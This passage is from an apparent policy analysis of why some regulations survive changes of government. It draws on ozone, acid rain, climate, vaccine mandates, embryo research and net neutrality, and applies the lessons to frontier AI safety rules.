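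Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied major repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012 in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015). They found that repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had just regained power after a long time in the minority. Democrats last controlled both chambers at the end of 2022, so they have not been waiting very long to regain control. They will also have few Republican AI statutes to repeal, because Trump has acted mainly through executive orders and agencies.

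These studies can overstate how much the choice of legal form matters. Politicians may put their least controversial policies into statutes and use orders for those that Congress would reject. Statutes would then last longer partly because their policies are more popular, and an unpopular AI rule would not gain all of that durability by becoming a statute. The records can also fail to show a change of mission. A researcher who counted only closures would list the safety institute as a survivor even though it had stopped publishing its reports.

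### An example with invented rates

The studies do not provide a yearly rate of repeal for AI safety rules, which are too few and too new. Suppose that a rule has a 3 per cent chance of repeal in each year of friendly government and a 15 per cent chance in each year of hostile government. To find its chance of lasting through four years of each, multiply the yearly chances of survival:

0.97^4 × 0.85^4 ≈ 0.885 × 0.522 ≈ 0.46

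If both parties accepted the rule and the risk stayed at 3 per cent a year, its chance of surviving all eight years would be 0.97^8, or about 78 per cent. If power kept alternating in the same way for sixteen years, the one-party rule would have about a 21 per cent chance of surviving, compared with about 61 per cent for the rule both parties accepted.

Most of the risk to the rule comes from the hostile years. If supporters halved the hostile rate to 7.5 per cent, the rule's chance of lasting eight years would rise from 46 to 65 per cent. Halving the friendly rate would raise it only to 49 per cent. Supporters would therefore gain more by reducing opposition in the other party than by making their own party more loyal to the rule.

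A rule that both parties accept may also be weaker than one backed by a single party. On average, the one-party rule would last through about 6.1 of the eight years and the shared rule through about 7.0, or 15 per cent longer. If the one-party rule did 30 per cent more good in each year in force, it would do more good over the whole period.

That comparison gives every year equal weight. If the most dangerous AI systems are likely to arrive in the eighth year, a rule's chance of surviving until then matters more, and the shared rule's chance is much higher. The one-party rule would need to be about 70 per cent more effective in that year to make up for the difference.

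In practice, the risk that a policy is revoked also changes over time. Biden's executive order on AI had almost no chance of being revoked while he was president, and then Trump revoked it on his first day in office. The risk that a statute is repealed is more likely to change with the size of the majorities in Congress.

### How a rule gains defenders

A rule may become harder to undo as people adapt to it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik compared reforms that lasted with others that Congress later weakened. One that lasted was Congress's 1978 decision to end federal control of airline fares and routes. New airlines entered the market, established ones reorganised their networks, and the agency that had controlled fares closed at the end of 1984. By then a return to the old system would have cost many companies money, and no agency was left to run it.

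The Tax Reform Act of 1986 passed with support from both parties and removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates, but later Congresses gradually added new ones. The benefits of the reform were spread among millions of taxpayers, few of whom had a reason to organise to defend it, while each industry had a strong reason to ask for its own tax break back.

Biden's reporting duty had little chance to gain defenders because it lasted less than fifteen months, affected a handful of developers and gave them few obvious benefits. The safety institute gained a defender in OpenAI, which by August 2026 was asking policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to the Associated Press. Developers may value government tests because the testers have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks that companies lack, or because voluntary testing makes stricter rules seem less necessary.

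If companies keep the promises they made in the September accord, audit firms will start to earn money from checking AI developers. They would then have a reason to lobby for compulsory audits under a president of either party. But the developers would choose and pay their auditors, so the firms might defend the audit requirement more eagerly than strict standards for the audits.

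## Ozone, acid rain and climate change: similar problems with different party histories

Companies sometimes end up defending a rule they fought, as chemical manufacturers did in the late 1980s. At about that time, American politicians faced three problems in the atmosphere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and cleaning fluids, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants was making rain acidic. Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases were warming the planet.

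Republican presidents backed strong measures against ozone loss and acid rain, and those measures are still law. The parties moved apart on climate change over the next twenty years, and every new administration since 2017 has undone much of the previous one's climate policy.

### Ozone

The United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays in 1978. In May 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, and in December 1986 governments began formal talks on limiting CFCs. Reagan administration officials disagreed about what to ask for. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted deep cuts, while Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group of officials who doubted the science or feared the cost. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), one White House aide warned that the administration could find itself allied with Germany's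 Green Party.

In May 1987 Reagan's economists estimated that a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits around 100 times the cost. They estimated that a further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 78,700. Reagan wrote in his diary on June 18 that he did not yet have the answers. By June 24 he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported.

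The National Security Archive credits Reagan's decision to the economists and Secretary of State George Shultz, though it calls the decision something of a mystery. American diplomats also argued that without a treaty, the courts would probably make the EPA restrict CFCs at home, which would hurt American companies but not their foreign competitors. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) similarly describes the treaty as a way to impose on other countries a level of protection that the United States already enforced.

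Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required them to freeze CFC production, then cut it by 20 per cent by 1994 and 50 per cent by 1999. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone* reports that the US Senate approved it 83 to 0 in March 1988, after two minutes of debate.

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back its search for replacements around 1980, when it expected little new regulation. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market justified the investment, and the industry's main lobby group supported an international limit. Ten days after the Senate vote, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A worldwide limit would create customers for its replacements and bind its competitors too. The prospect of regulation had given DuPont a reason to develop substitutes, so the substitutes were partly a result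 of the policy as well as a reason for its success.

Margaret Thatcher's government resisted deep cuts in CFCs during the Montreal talks, when Britain had a large CFC producer, ICI. In 1988 Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, began to speak publicly about the danger to the ozone layer, and in March 1989 she hosted an international conference on it in London. Governments met there again in June 1990 and agreed that richer countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000.

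Every country has since ratified the protocol, but American support for extending it is no longer unanimous. E&E News' *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate* reported that the Senate voted 69 to 27 in 2022 to join the Kigali Amendment, which phases down the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. All 27 opponents were Republicans, but 21 other Republicans voted in favour.

### Acid rain

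Congress argued about acid rain for most of the 1980s without passing a law. The dispute was more regional than partisan, because Midwestern power plants burned high-sulphur coal and the wind carried their pollution to New England and Canada. Reagan wanted more research. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Senate Democratic leader, protected his state's coal miners. In January 1989 George H. W. Bush, who had promised to be an environmental president, succeeded Reagan, and George Mitchell of Maine, who had long wanted acid rain controls, succeeded Byrd.

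Bush's staff worked with the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group whose economist Daniel Dudek helped design a market in pollution permits. In such a market, the government limits total emissions and issues permits for that amount, each covering one ton. A company that can cut its pollution cheaply can sell its spare permits to one whose cuts would cost more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two plants must together cut 20 tons. One can do it for $100 a ton and the other for $400. If each cuts 10 tons, the total cost is $5,000. If the cheaper plant cuts all 20 and sells 10 permits to the other, the total cost is $2,000 and the air is just as clean. At $200 a permit, both plants save money.

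Bush accepted a permanent limit on emissions, which many conservatives disliked, and the Environmental Defense Fund accepted emissions trading, which other environmentalists condemned as selling a right to pollute. Each could vouch for the plan to people who would have distrusted the other.

In 1990 the Senate passed its version of the Clean Air Act amendments by 89 votes to 11, and the House passed its version by 401 to 21. The senators who voted no included coal-state Democrats as well as conservative Republicans. In October the House approved the final text by 401 to 25 and the Senate by 89 to 10, and Bush signed it in November. The law required power plants to cut sulphur dioxide by 10 million tons a year from the 1980 level.

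Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) write in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that the programme worked well. They attribute much of the saving to earlier railway deregulation, which happened to make low-sulphur coal from the West cheaper to transport. The permit market later collapsed after court decisions and new pollution rules, although Congress never repealed the 1990 limit. A statute can therefore stay in force after the mechanism its supporters were proudest of has stopped mattering.

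### Climate policy in the United States

At first, climate change seemed likely to follow the same course. Bush promised during his 1988 campaign to act on the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention. The convention set no binding limits on emissions, and the Senate approved it without a recorded vote.

Democrats were not ready for strict limits either. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or bind rich countries but not developing ones. Vice-President Al Gore still helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol that December, but President Bill Clinton never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush later cited the vote as proof of "a clear consensus" against Kyoto, in a statement that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*.

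| Year | Proposal | Result | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Senate bill to cap emissions, by Republican John McCain and Democrat Joseph Lieberman | Failed, 43 to 55 | 6 |
| 2009 | House bill for a national market in emissions permits | Passed the House, 219 to 212; no Senate vote | 8 |
| 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act, mostly subsidies for clean energy | Passed, 51 to 50 and 220 to 207 | 0 |

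After losing the 2000 presidential election, Gore became the world's best-known climate campaigner, with a film in 2006 and a Nobel Peace Prize in 2007. His prominence gave Republicans such as Inglis an easy reason to ignore the subject, which fits Merkley and Stecula's finding about Democratic messages and Republican scepticism. But in 2008 the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich still appeared in an advertisement for Gore's climate campaign group, and McCain ran for president promising a market in carbon permits.

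The parties split more sharply after Barack Obama took office in 2009. The economy was in recession, and groups with fossil fuel money were pressing Republicans to oppose any limit on emissions. The 2009 House bill used the same basic mechanism as Bush's acid rain programme, and Schmalensee and Stavins find it ironic that conservatives were by then demonising a policy that Republican administrations had introduced. Region still influenced votes, as 44 Democrats also opposed the bill, many of them from places that depended on coal, oil or farming.

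In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act without any Republican votes, using reconciliation to avoid a filibuster. The act relied on tax credits, partly because companies and workers who benefited might defend them later. Much of the resulting factory investment went to Republican districts, and some Republicans asked their leaders to keep the credits.

In July 2025 Republicans cut the law back through reconciliation, in the same budget bill that had briefly contained the AI moratorium. The Senate vote was again 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie. Congress ended the tax credits for electric cars and set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects, but kept much of the support for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture. The law's beneficiaries therefore saved part of it, mostly the support for industries that Republicans already liked.

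Regulations fared worse. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle standards that depended on it. *Trump repeals EPA's ability to regulate climate pollution* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes a former official in George W. Bush's EPA who said that no future EPA will be able to regulate carbon dioxide if the courts uphold the repeal. That may be too sweeping, because separate findings for power plants and aircraft stayed in place (Beveridge & Diamond, *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*). Twenty-four states have joined a legal challenge to the repeal (Mondaq, *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026).

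The administration designed the repeal to be hard to reverse. The EPA argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to set vehicle standards to address climate change. If judges agree, a Democratic president would need a new law from Congress to reverse the decision, because new scientific evidence would not be enough.

Carbon rules for power plants have changed with almost every new president. Obama's EPA issued a rule in 2015, Trump's replaced it in 2019, and Biden's wrote a stricter one in 2024. In September 2026, Trump's EPA repealed most of Biden's rule and proposed removing the remaining limits on new plants, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026). The EPA (2026) claims savings of more than $300 billion, while environmental groups expect more pollution that harms health.

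Obama's rule never took effect. It aimed to cut power plants' carbon dioxide emissions by 32 per cent from the 2005 level by 2030, and the country met that goal years early because gas and renewables replaced coal, as Michigan Public's *Trump's EPA repeals pollution limits on fossil fuel power plants* (2026) notes. A rule's fate is therefore an unreliable guide to what happened to the problem.

### Britain's Climate Change Act

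In Britain, a Conservative leader pushed a reluctant Labour government to pass a climate law. Friends of the Earth drafted a bill in 2005, and MPs from the three main parties introduced it. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader that December, wanted to improve his party's image. He published his own draft in September 2006 and pressed Tony Blair in Parliament to legislate. The government agreed two months later.

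Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government told Carbon Brief that Cameron's enthusiasm had helped David Miliband, the environment secretary, persuade a sceptical Treasury (*What the Climate Change Act does*, 2025). Labour ministers also did not want their party to be the only major one opposing a bill. The law was therefore a product of competition between two parties that both wanted credit for it.

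The House of Commons passed the bill on October 28, 2008, by 463 votes to 3, according to *Commons Journal 264* (House of Commons, 2008). Carbon Brief gives 465 to 5, apparently because it includes the two MPs on each side who counted the votes, and finds that 131 Conservatives voted in favour. The bill had passed an earlier stage in June by 344 to 3, but fewer than a third of Conservative MPs had voted for it, as the Labour MP Colin Challen (2008) complained in *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill [lords]*. Challen wanted to embarrass the Conservatives, but his complaint was fair, because a vote on a popular bill can look nearly unanimous when MPs who dislike it stay away.

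The Act set a binding target for 2050 and required the government to adopt an emissions limit for each five-year period. It also created an independent committee to advise on those limits, but left ministers to choose their own policies. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target from an 80 per cent cut to net zero, which means Britain may add no more greenhouse gas to the air than it removes. No MP objected (Cuff, *Net zero law passes Commons without any objections*). The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that Conservative ministers' plans for meeting the targets were unlawful.

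In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. She accepted that climate change is real but said Labour's laws had "loaded us with costs", as The Independent reported in *Tories pledge to scrap landmark climate legislation in favour of ‘cheap’ energy*. May called Badenoch's plan a "retrograde step". Reform UK, a populist party to the right of the Conservatives, also opposed net zero and was leading the polls.

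By July 2026 Badenoch was vowing to bar people who still believed in net-zero targets from standing as Conservative candidates. Left Foot Forward is a left-wing website, but its article *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs* (2026) quotes her directly from The Telegraph. If she follows through, the next group of Conservative MPs will include few defenders of a law their party helped create.

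In June 2026 the Commons approved the next limit under the Act, an 87 per cent cut from 1990 levels for 2038 to 2042. The Conservatives and Reform opposed it, and it passed by 238 votes to 94, according to CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*.

The Act has lasted eighteen years and survived changes of government in 2010 and 2024. That is a good record, given that British laws are easier to repeal than American ones. A party with a majority in the Commons can usually repeal a law, and the House of Lords can only delay it. But the vote of 2008 did not bind later Conservative leaders. Cameron had supported climate action partly to win over voters in the centre, and that reason weakened once the party began losing voters to parties on its right.

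### Why the histories differ

| Case | Who had to change | Substitutes when politicians first acted | Main sponsor on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | A few chemical producers and their customers | In development | Reagan |
| Acid rain | Mostly coal-fired power plants | Low-sulphur coal and equipment to clean exhaust gases | George H. W. Bush |
| Climate, United States | Energy, transport, farming and heavy industry | Mostly expensive | McCain, without most of his party |
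| Climate, Britain | The same industries | Mostly expensive | Cameron |

Sunstein attributes the contrast between the ozone and climate treaties to their costs and benefits. The United States expected to gain far more than it spent on ozone, even if it acted alone, but expected to lose from Kyoto. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), the sociologist Reiner Grundmann rejects the idea that cost-benefit analysis explains the Montreal agreement. The dates partly support him, because the State Department and the EPA were already calling for a 95 per cent reduction in February 1987, three months before Reagan's economists produced their figures. The analysis therefore did not start the policy, though it may have helped to win over Reagan and other doubters.

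Cost also explains the original difference between the problems better than it explains later changes. When Britain adopted net zero, its advisory committee expected the target to require investment of 1 to 2 per cent of national income. The committee's latest estimate of the net cost is 0.2 per cent. The two figures measure slightly different things, but expected costs clearly fell while the Conservatives were turning against the target. Voters may have cared more about their energy bills, which had risen mainly because of gas prices.

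The number of industries matters too. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, argued that far more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, so far more of them have to change. That gives more companies a reason to fund opposition. But they already had that reason in 2008, when both McCain and Cameron supported limits on emissions, so it doesn't by itself explain why most Republicans would not support limits a few years later.

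Substitutes made ozone protection cheap enough for rich countries to help poorer ones take part, as Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out. Who sells the substitutes also matters. DuPont could replace its old product with its own substitute, but a coal company cannot easily start making solar panels, so cheaper solar power gives it more reason to oppose climate policy. This may be why Republican support for climate policy did not recover as clean energy became cheaper.

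Party sponsorship can explain all three American cases. The best evidence is emissions trading, which many Republicans accepted under George H. W. Bush and rejected under Obama. But having a Democratic champion was not enough to divide the parties over ozone. Al Gore was prominent on ozone as well as climate change, and Bush mocked him as "ozone man" in the 1992 campaign. That same year, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster end to CFCs, which Gore had urged, and Bush brought the American deadline forward.

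Three cases cannot show which of these causes mattered most. Ozone and acid rain had fewer affected companies, better substitutes and a Republican president's support, while climate policy had none of these advantages for most of its history. The causes also influence one another, since a president is more likely to take up a problem that looks cheap to solve. The parties in Congress also grew further apart on almost every issue between 1990 and 2009, so a costly acid rain bill might have become partisan if it had come up twenty years later.

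Britain offers some evidence that a sponsor on the right can make up for high costs for quite a long time, since the Conservatives supported an expensive climate policy for about nineteen years after Cameron took it up. But Britain had already replaced much of its coal with gas in the 1990s, which made its early targets easier to meet. Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was the more reluctant of the two countries on ozone and the keener on climate, so national interests probably mattered as well as parties.

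Rules for frontier AI could resemble either history, depending on what they require. Only a few companies build the most capable models, much as a few made most CFCs, and a company whose model passes a safety test can still sell it. A long halt to development would be closer to a limit on fossil fuels, because developers have no substitute to sell and many other businesses now depend on their models. On this evidence, a testing rule has a better chance than a halt of keeping support in both parties, even if the same politicians back both.

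## Vaccines, embryo research and net neutrality: how the route to a rule affected its fate

An agency, a legislature or a president could impose the same duty on companies to test AI models. We can learn little about whether it matters who imposes a rule by comparing ozone with climate change, because the two problems differed so much in cost. The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines are a closer comparison. Both protect against sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer, but most American states came to require the hepatitis B vaccine with little argument and refused to require the HPV vaccine.

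### Hepatitis B and HPV

The hepatitis B vaccine came into use in the early 1980s, mainly for people at high risk. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, recommended it for all infants, and over the following years most states required it for school attendance. Many states needed no new law because their legislatures had already let health officials update the list of required vaccines. By 2006 more than 90 per cent of 13- and 14-year-olds had received it.

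The human papillomavirus (HPV) is the main cause of cervical cancer. In 2006 the Food and Drug Administration approved Merck's HPV vaccine, Gardasil, through a faster procedure for serious diseases, at first only for girls and women. The CDC soon recommended it for girls aged 11 and 12. Merck then lobbied state legislatures to require the vaccine, partly by paying Women in Government, an association of female state legislators. Merck had a commercial reason to hurry because GlaxoSmithKline was preparing a rival vaccine.

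On February 2, 2007, Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered that girls have the HPV vaccine before entering sixth grade. Parents could refuse on grounds of religion or conscience, as Tanne (2007) reported in *Texas governor is criticised for decision to vaccinate all girls against HPV*. Perry was popular with religious conservatives, the most likely opponents, so his support could have been persuasive because it was unexpected.

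His links to Merck undermined the order. One of the company's lobbyists was his former chief of staff, according to MPR News' *Failed HPV requirement haunts Perry's campaign* (2011), and Merck's political committee had given to his campaign. Press reports at the time put that gift at only $6,000, but it gave people another reason to think he might have issued the order. Leading Republicans in the legislature had not expected the order, and one told the Texas Tribune they were "stunned".

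In April the Texas House voted 135 to 2 for a bill barring the state from requiring HPV shots until at least 2011, The New York Times (2007) reported. Some of Governor Perry's supporters thought he had abused his power. Perry did not veto the bill, and no girl had to be vaccinated under his order. Merck had stopped lobbying for mandates in February, while about 20 other states were considering bills on the vaccine, according to JURIST's *Texas legislators move to rescind governor’s HPV vaccine order* (2007).

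Only two legislators voted against the bill, so the dispute in Texas was not between the parties. Legislators objected both to the vaccine and to the governor acting without them. Vaccination continued after the defeat, and in 2011 a state programme provided 308,680 doses to children whose parents had agreed, according to the Texas Tribune's *Despite Mandate Flap, State Has Offered HPV Vaccine for Years* (2012).

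#### Kahan's argument

The Yale legal scholar Dan Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, argued that the conflict was avoidable. People usually learn about science from others they trust, most of whom share their values. That works well until they hear that their group and others have taken opposite sides. They then start to treat an opinion about a risk as a sign of loyalty, and trust experts based on which side the experts seem to be on.

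Parents generally heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from a paediatrician they had chosen, whereas many first heard about the HPV vaccine Gardasil from news of a political fight over girls, sex and parents' rights. Kahan thinks that without fast approval and the campaign for mandates, regulators would have approved HPV vaccines for both sexes about three years later, and health officials could have handled them as usual. Insurance and federal programmes would have paid for the shots in the meantime. Religious groups had said they would oppose only a mandate, not approval of the vaccine.

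His evidence includes an experiment that he and four colleagues published in 2010. When they gave Americans balanced information about the HPV vaccine, the views of people with traditional, individualist values moved further from those of people with egalitarian values. In other versions, the arguments came from fictional experts whose values participants could guess. The split widened when each expert argued for the side his values suggested and disappeared when the experts swapped sides, according to *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017).

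This is good evidence that signs of group conflict affect how people judge a vaccine, but less direct evidence about the effect of the route to a rule. The researchers measured opinions, not vaccinations, and did not compare an announcement by a health board with a bill in a legislature. A controversial decision by a board might also have produced months of hostile news.

Kahan also compares vaccination rates. When he wrote, 33 per cent of adolescent girls and 7 per cent of boys had completed the HPV series, far below the 90 per cent for hepatitis B. But most states required the hepatitis B vaccine for school and almost none required the HPV vaccine, so the gap is partly due to mandates. A meningitis vaccine that the CDC recommended at the same age is a fairer comparison. In 2012 about 74 per cent of teenagers had received it, while 54 per cent of girls had received at least one dose of HPV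 vaccine. Parents or doctors did seem to treat HPV differently, but these figures cannot show that Merck's campaign was the reason.

The two vaccines also differed in ways that had nothing to do with Merck's lobbying:

- The CDC recommended hepatitis B vaccination for babies of both sexes, whose parents did not have to think about when their daughters might start having sex.
- Hepatitis B also spreads from mother to child at birth and through blood, so its vaccine was easier to present as ordinary protection for children.
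- Doctors had used the hepatitis B vaccine for about ten years before the CDC recommended it for every infant. Perry issued his order eight months after Gardasil's approval.
- Gardasil cost nearly $400 for a full course.

The older vaccine, for hepatitis B, also drew some controversy. A House subcommittee held a hearing in 1999 on whether it was harming children, but neither party ever made hepatitis B vaccination a cause.

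Rhode Island's experience fits Kahan's view but is weak evidence for it. In 2015, the state's health department used the ordinary administrative process to require the HPV vaccine for seventh-graders, and the requirement survived protests from some parents. It may have survived for other reasons, though. By then the vaccine was for boys as well as girls, and Rhode Island is a small, mostly Democratic state that already had high vaccination rates.

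#### What the administrative route left exposed

Health officials can usually remove a requirement by the same process they used to add it. Florida's legislature required measles, polio and several other vaccines by statute, while the health department added hepatitis B, chickenpox and two more by rule, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026). Governor Ron DeSantis and his surgeon general wanted to end all the mandates, but no legislator filed a bill in 2026 to repeal those in the statute, CBS News' *Florida drops bid to widen school vaccine exemptions* reports. The department went ahead with a proposal to drop the four it controls.

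Opponents have challenged that proposal before an administrative judge, who refused to limit the number of plaintiffs (Sexton, 2026, *Number of plaintiffs in vaccine rule challenge grows by two*). The hearing is due to start on December 14, 2026. Public support for school vaccine requirements does not seem to have deterred the department. In a national poll, 81 per cent of parents supported them, according to KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*.

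The federal advice behind such requirements has also become a target. Since 1964 a committee of outside experts has reviewed vaccines for the government (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary, dismissed all 17 members. The new members he chose voted that December to weaken the recommendation that newborns receive the hepatitis B vaccine.

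A federal judge set that vote aside in March 2026. The administration appealed only his ruling on the appointments, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Trump has also signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, as reported in Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

So an expert body can keep a subject out of party politics only while politicians leave the body alone. With hepatitis B, that arrangement lasted for decades, much longer than Perry's order. But anyone proposing to leave AI safety standards to a technical agency should ask who appoints its experts and who can dismiss them.

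### Embryo research in Britain and the United States

Britain put its rules for embryo research in a statute, while American presidents mostly set theirs by deciding what the government would fund. The issue of how to regulate this research arose in both countries after the 1978 birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Scientists could now study human embryos in a laboratory. Some people regarded destroying an embryo as killing a human being, while others saw the research as a chance to treat infertility and disease.

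#### Britain

In 1982 Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on human fertilisation and embryology. Its members included doctors, lawyers and a theologian. The committee recommended in 1984 that the law allow research on an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence from a new regulator. Around then, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Three members opposed all such research.

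Parliament might easily have banned embryo research. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister, that would have stopped it. His opponents used procedure to delay the bill until it ran out of time. Meanwhile the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary body to license research, and scientists began explaining their work to MPs.

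When the government finally brought in its own bill, it offered Parliament two versions of the main clause, one banning research and one permitting it. The parties did not tell their members how to vote, and in April 1990 MPs chose to permit research by 364 votes to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made it a crime to keep an embryo in a laboratory beyond 14 days. It also created a regulator, whose chair could not be a doctor or an embryo researcher.

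Later governments expanded the permitted research but kept the limit. Under Labour, Parliament allowed embryo research into serious diseases in 2001, which opened the way to work on embryonic stem cells. In 2008 it allowed some embryos that combine human and animal material. Under a Conservative-led coalition in 2015, it approved a technique that uses a donor's egg to prevent certain inherited diseases. MPs had free votes on all these questions, although in 2008 the Labour government agreed to one on hybrid embryos only after some Catholic ministers objected.

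The regulator was less secure than the 14-day limit. In 2010 the coalition government planned to abolish it and give its work to other bodies, as part of a general cut in the number of public agencies. Patients' groups and scientists objected, and ministers dropped the plan in 2013. By then clinics and researchers had worked under the regulator for more than twenty years, and many preferred it to a replacement that did not know the field.

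#### The United States

A thoughtful expert report does not seem to be enough by itself. In 1979, five years before Warnock, an American ethics board reached much the same conclusion, that research on embryos up to 14 days old could be acceptable. But federal rules required the board's approval before the government could fund IVF research, and officials let the board lapse in 1980. The government then could not fund the research until Congress removed the requirement in 1993.

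In January 1996 Congress added the Dickey-Wicker amendment to a spending law. It bars federal money for research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. It was later unclear whether the ban covered research on embryonic stem cells, because scientists destroy an embryo to obtain the cells but can then grow them for years. In 1999 government lawyers concluded that research on existing cells was a separate activity that the government could fund.

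President George W. Bush announced a compromise on August 9, 2001. The government would fund research only on groups of stem cells, known as lines, that scientists had already obtained. He said there were more than 60, but only about 20 proved usable. In 2006 Congress voted to widen the policy, with support from 19 Republican senators, and Bush vetoed the bill. He vetoed a similar one in 2007.

Barack Obama removed Bush's limit by executive order on March 9, 2009, seven weeks after taking office. In 2010 a judge ruled that the funding violated the Dickey-Wicker amendment and stopped it for about two weeks, but an appeals court disagreed. Congress never put Obama's policy into a statute, although its supporters had won majority votes in both chambers before he became president.

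Donald Trump left Obama's order in place throughout his first term. His administration restricted research with fetal tissue from abortions in 2019, and the Biden administration reversed most of those restrictions in 2021. In January 2026, after Trump returned to office, the National Institutes of Health stopped funding research with such tissue and said it would seek comments on reducing reliance on embryonic stem cells. Researchers therefore faced new uncertainty even though Obama's order was still in force.

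States filled some of the gap. In 2004 Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research, and in 2020 they approved another $5.5 billion. This protected scientists in California from changes in federal policy, but laboratories in states with less money or stricter laws had no such help.

The British route probably explains part of the difference. A free vote let MPs disagree without committing their parties, and the statute covered private laboratories as well as public ones. But Britain had no large movement that tied embryo research to abortion and abortion to one party. American legislators could have held a similar debate and still split along party lines, and perhaps passed a ban.

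### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers must treat traffic equally. Under it, a provider may not block a lawful website, slow down a rival's video service or charge companies for faster delivery. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has made and repealed such rules. It normally has five members, at most three of them from the same party. The president chooses the chair, so control of the commission usually changes soon after control of the White House.

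| Decision | In favour | Against | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, February 2015 | 3 Democrats | 2 Republicans | An appeals court upheld it in 2016 |
| Repeal, December 2017 | 3 Republicans | 2 Democrats | An appeals court upheld most of it in 2019 |
| Restoration, April 2024 | 3 Democrats | 2 Republicans | An appeals court suspended it in August 2024 and struck it down in January 2025 |

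The dispute was largely about how to classify broadband under the Communications Act of 1934. The act, as Congress later amended it, gives the FCC strong powers over telecommunications services, such as telephone networks, and much weaker ones over information services. In 2014 a court rejected earlier net neutrality rules because the FCC had adopted them while treating broadband as an information service. Obama then publicly urged the FCC to reclassify broadband as a telecommunications service, which it did in 2015. Republicans objected that a law written for telephones would discourage investment and could lead to price controls.

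Ordinary voters were less divided. In a University of Maryland poll shortly before the 2017 repeal, 83 per cent of registered voters, including 75 per cent of Republicans, opposed it after reading arguments on both sides. The three Republican commissioners repealed the rules anyway. They did not have to stand for election, and few people were likely to base their vote for Congress on the issue.

In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel the repeal under the Congressional Review Act, with help from three Republicans, but the House never voted on it. In 2019 the House, now controlled by Democrats, passed a bill to restore the rules with one Republican in favour, but the Senate ignored it. Under Biden, the FCC was split 2 to 2 for more than two and a half years because the Senate had not confirmed a fifth member, so the commission could not start restoring the rules until late 2023.

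The 2024 restoration never took effect. On January 2, 2025, three judges, all appointed by Republican presidents, ruled that broadband is an information service under the law. The Supreme Court had decided six months earlier that judges no longer had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A later commission could try to reverse the 2017 repeal, but because of that decision, supporters now need a new law from Congress unless another court disagrees.

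The 2015 federal net neutrality rules were in force from June 2015 to June 2018, only three of the ten years between the first vote and the final ruling.

#### What the states preserved

State laws were more durable. In March 2018, Washington became the first state to pass a net neutrality law after the federal repeal. Its House approved the bill 93 to 5, with Republicans supporting much the same protections that every Republican on the FCC had voted to remove. California passed a stricter law that September. The Trump Justice Department sued within hours of the governor signing the law, and the Biden Justice Department dropped the case in 2021.

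When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, it also declared that no state could adopt similar ones. In 2019 an appeals court upheld the repeal but rejected the ban on state rules, because the commission had given up the powers it needed to override the states so broadly when it moved broadband into a more lightly regulated category. The Federal Trade Commission could face a similar objection if it tries to preempt state AI laws.

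One state's law can also affect people elsewhere. In 2021 AT&T stopped letting companies pay to exempt their services from customers' data limits. It blamed California's law but ended the practice nationwide, because internet traffic does not follow state borders. Most states have no such law, though, so their residents' protection depends on providers finding it easier to follow one policy everywhere.

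### Features of the rules that lasted

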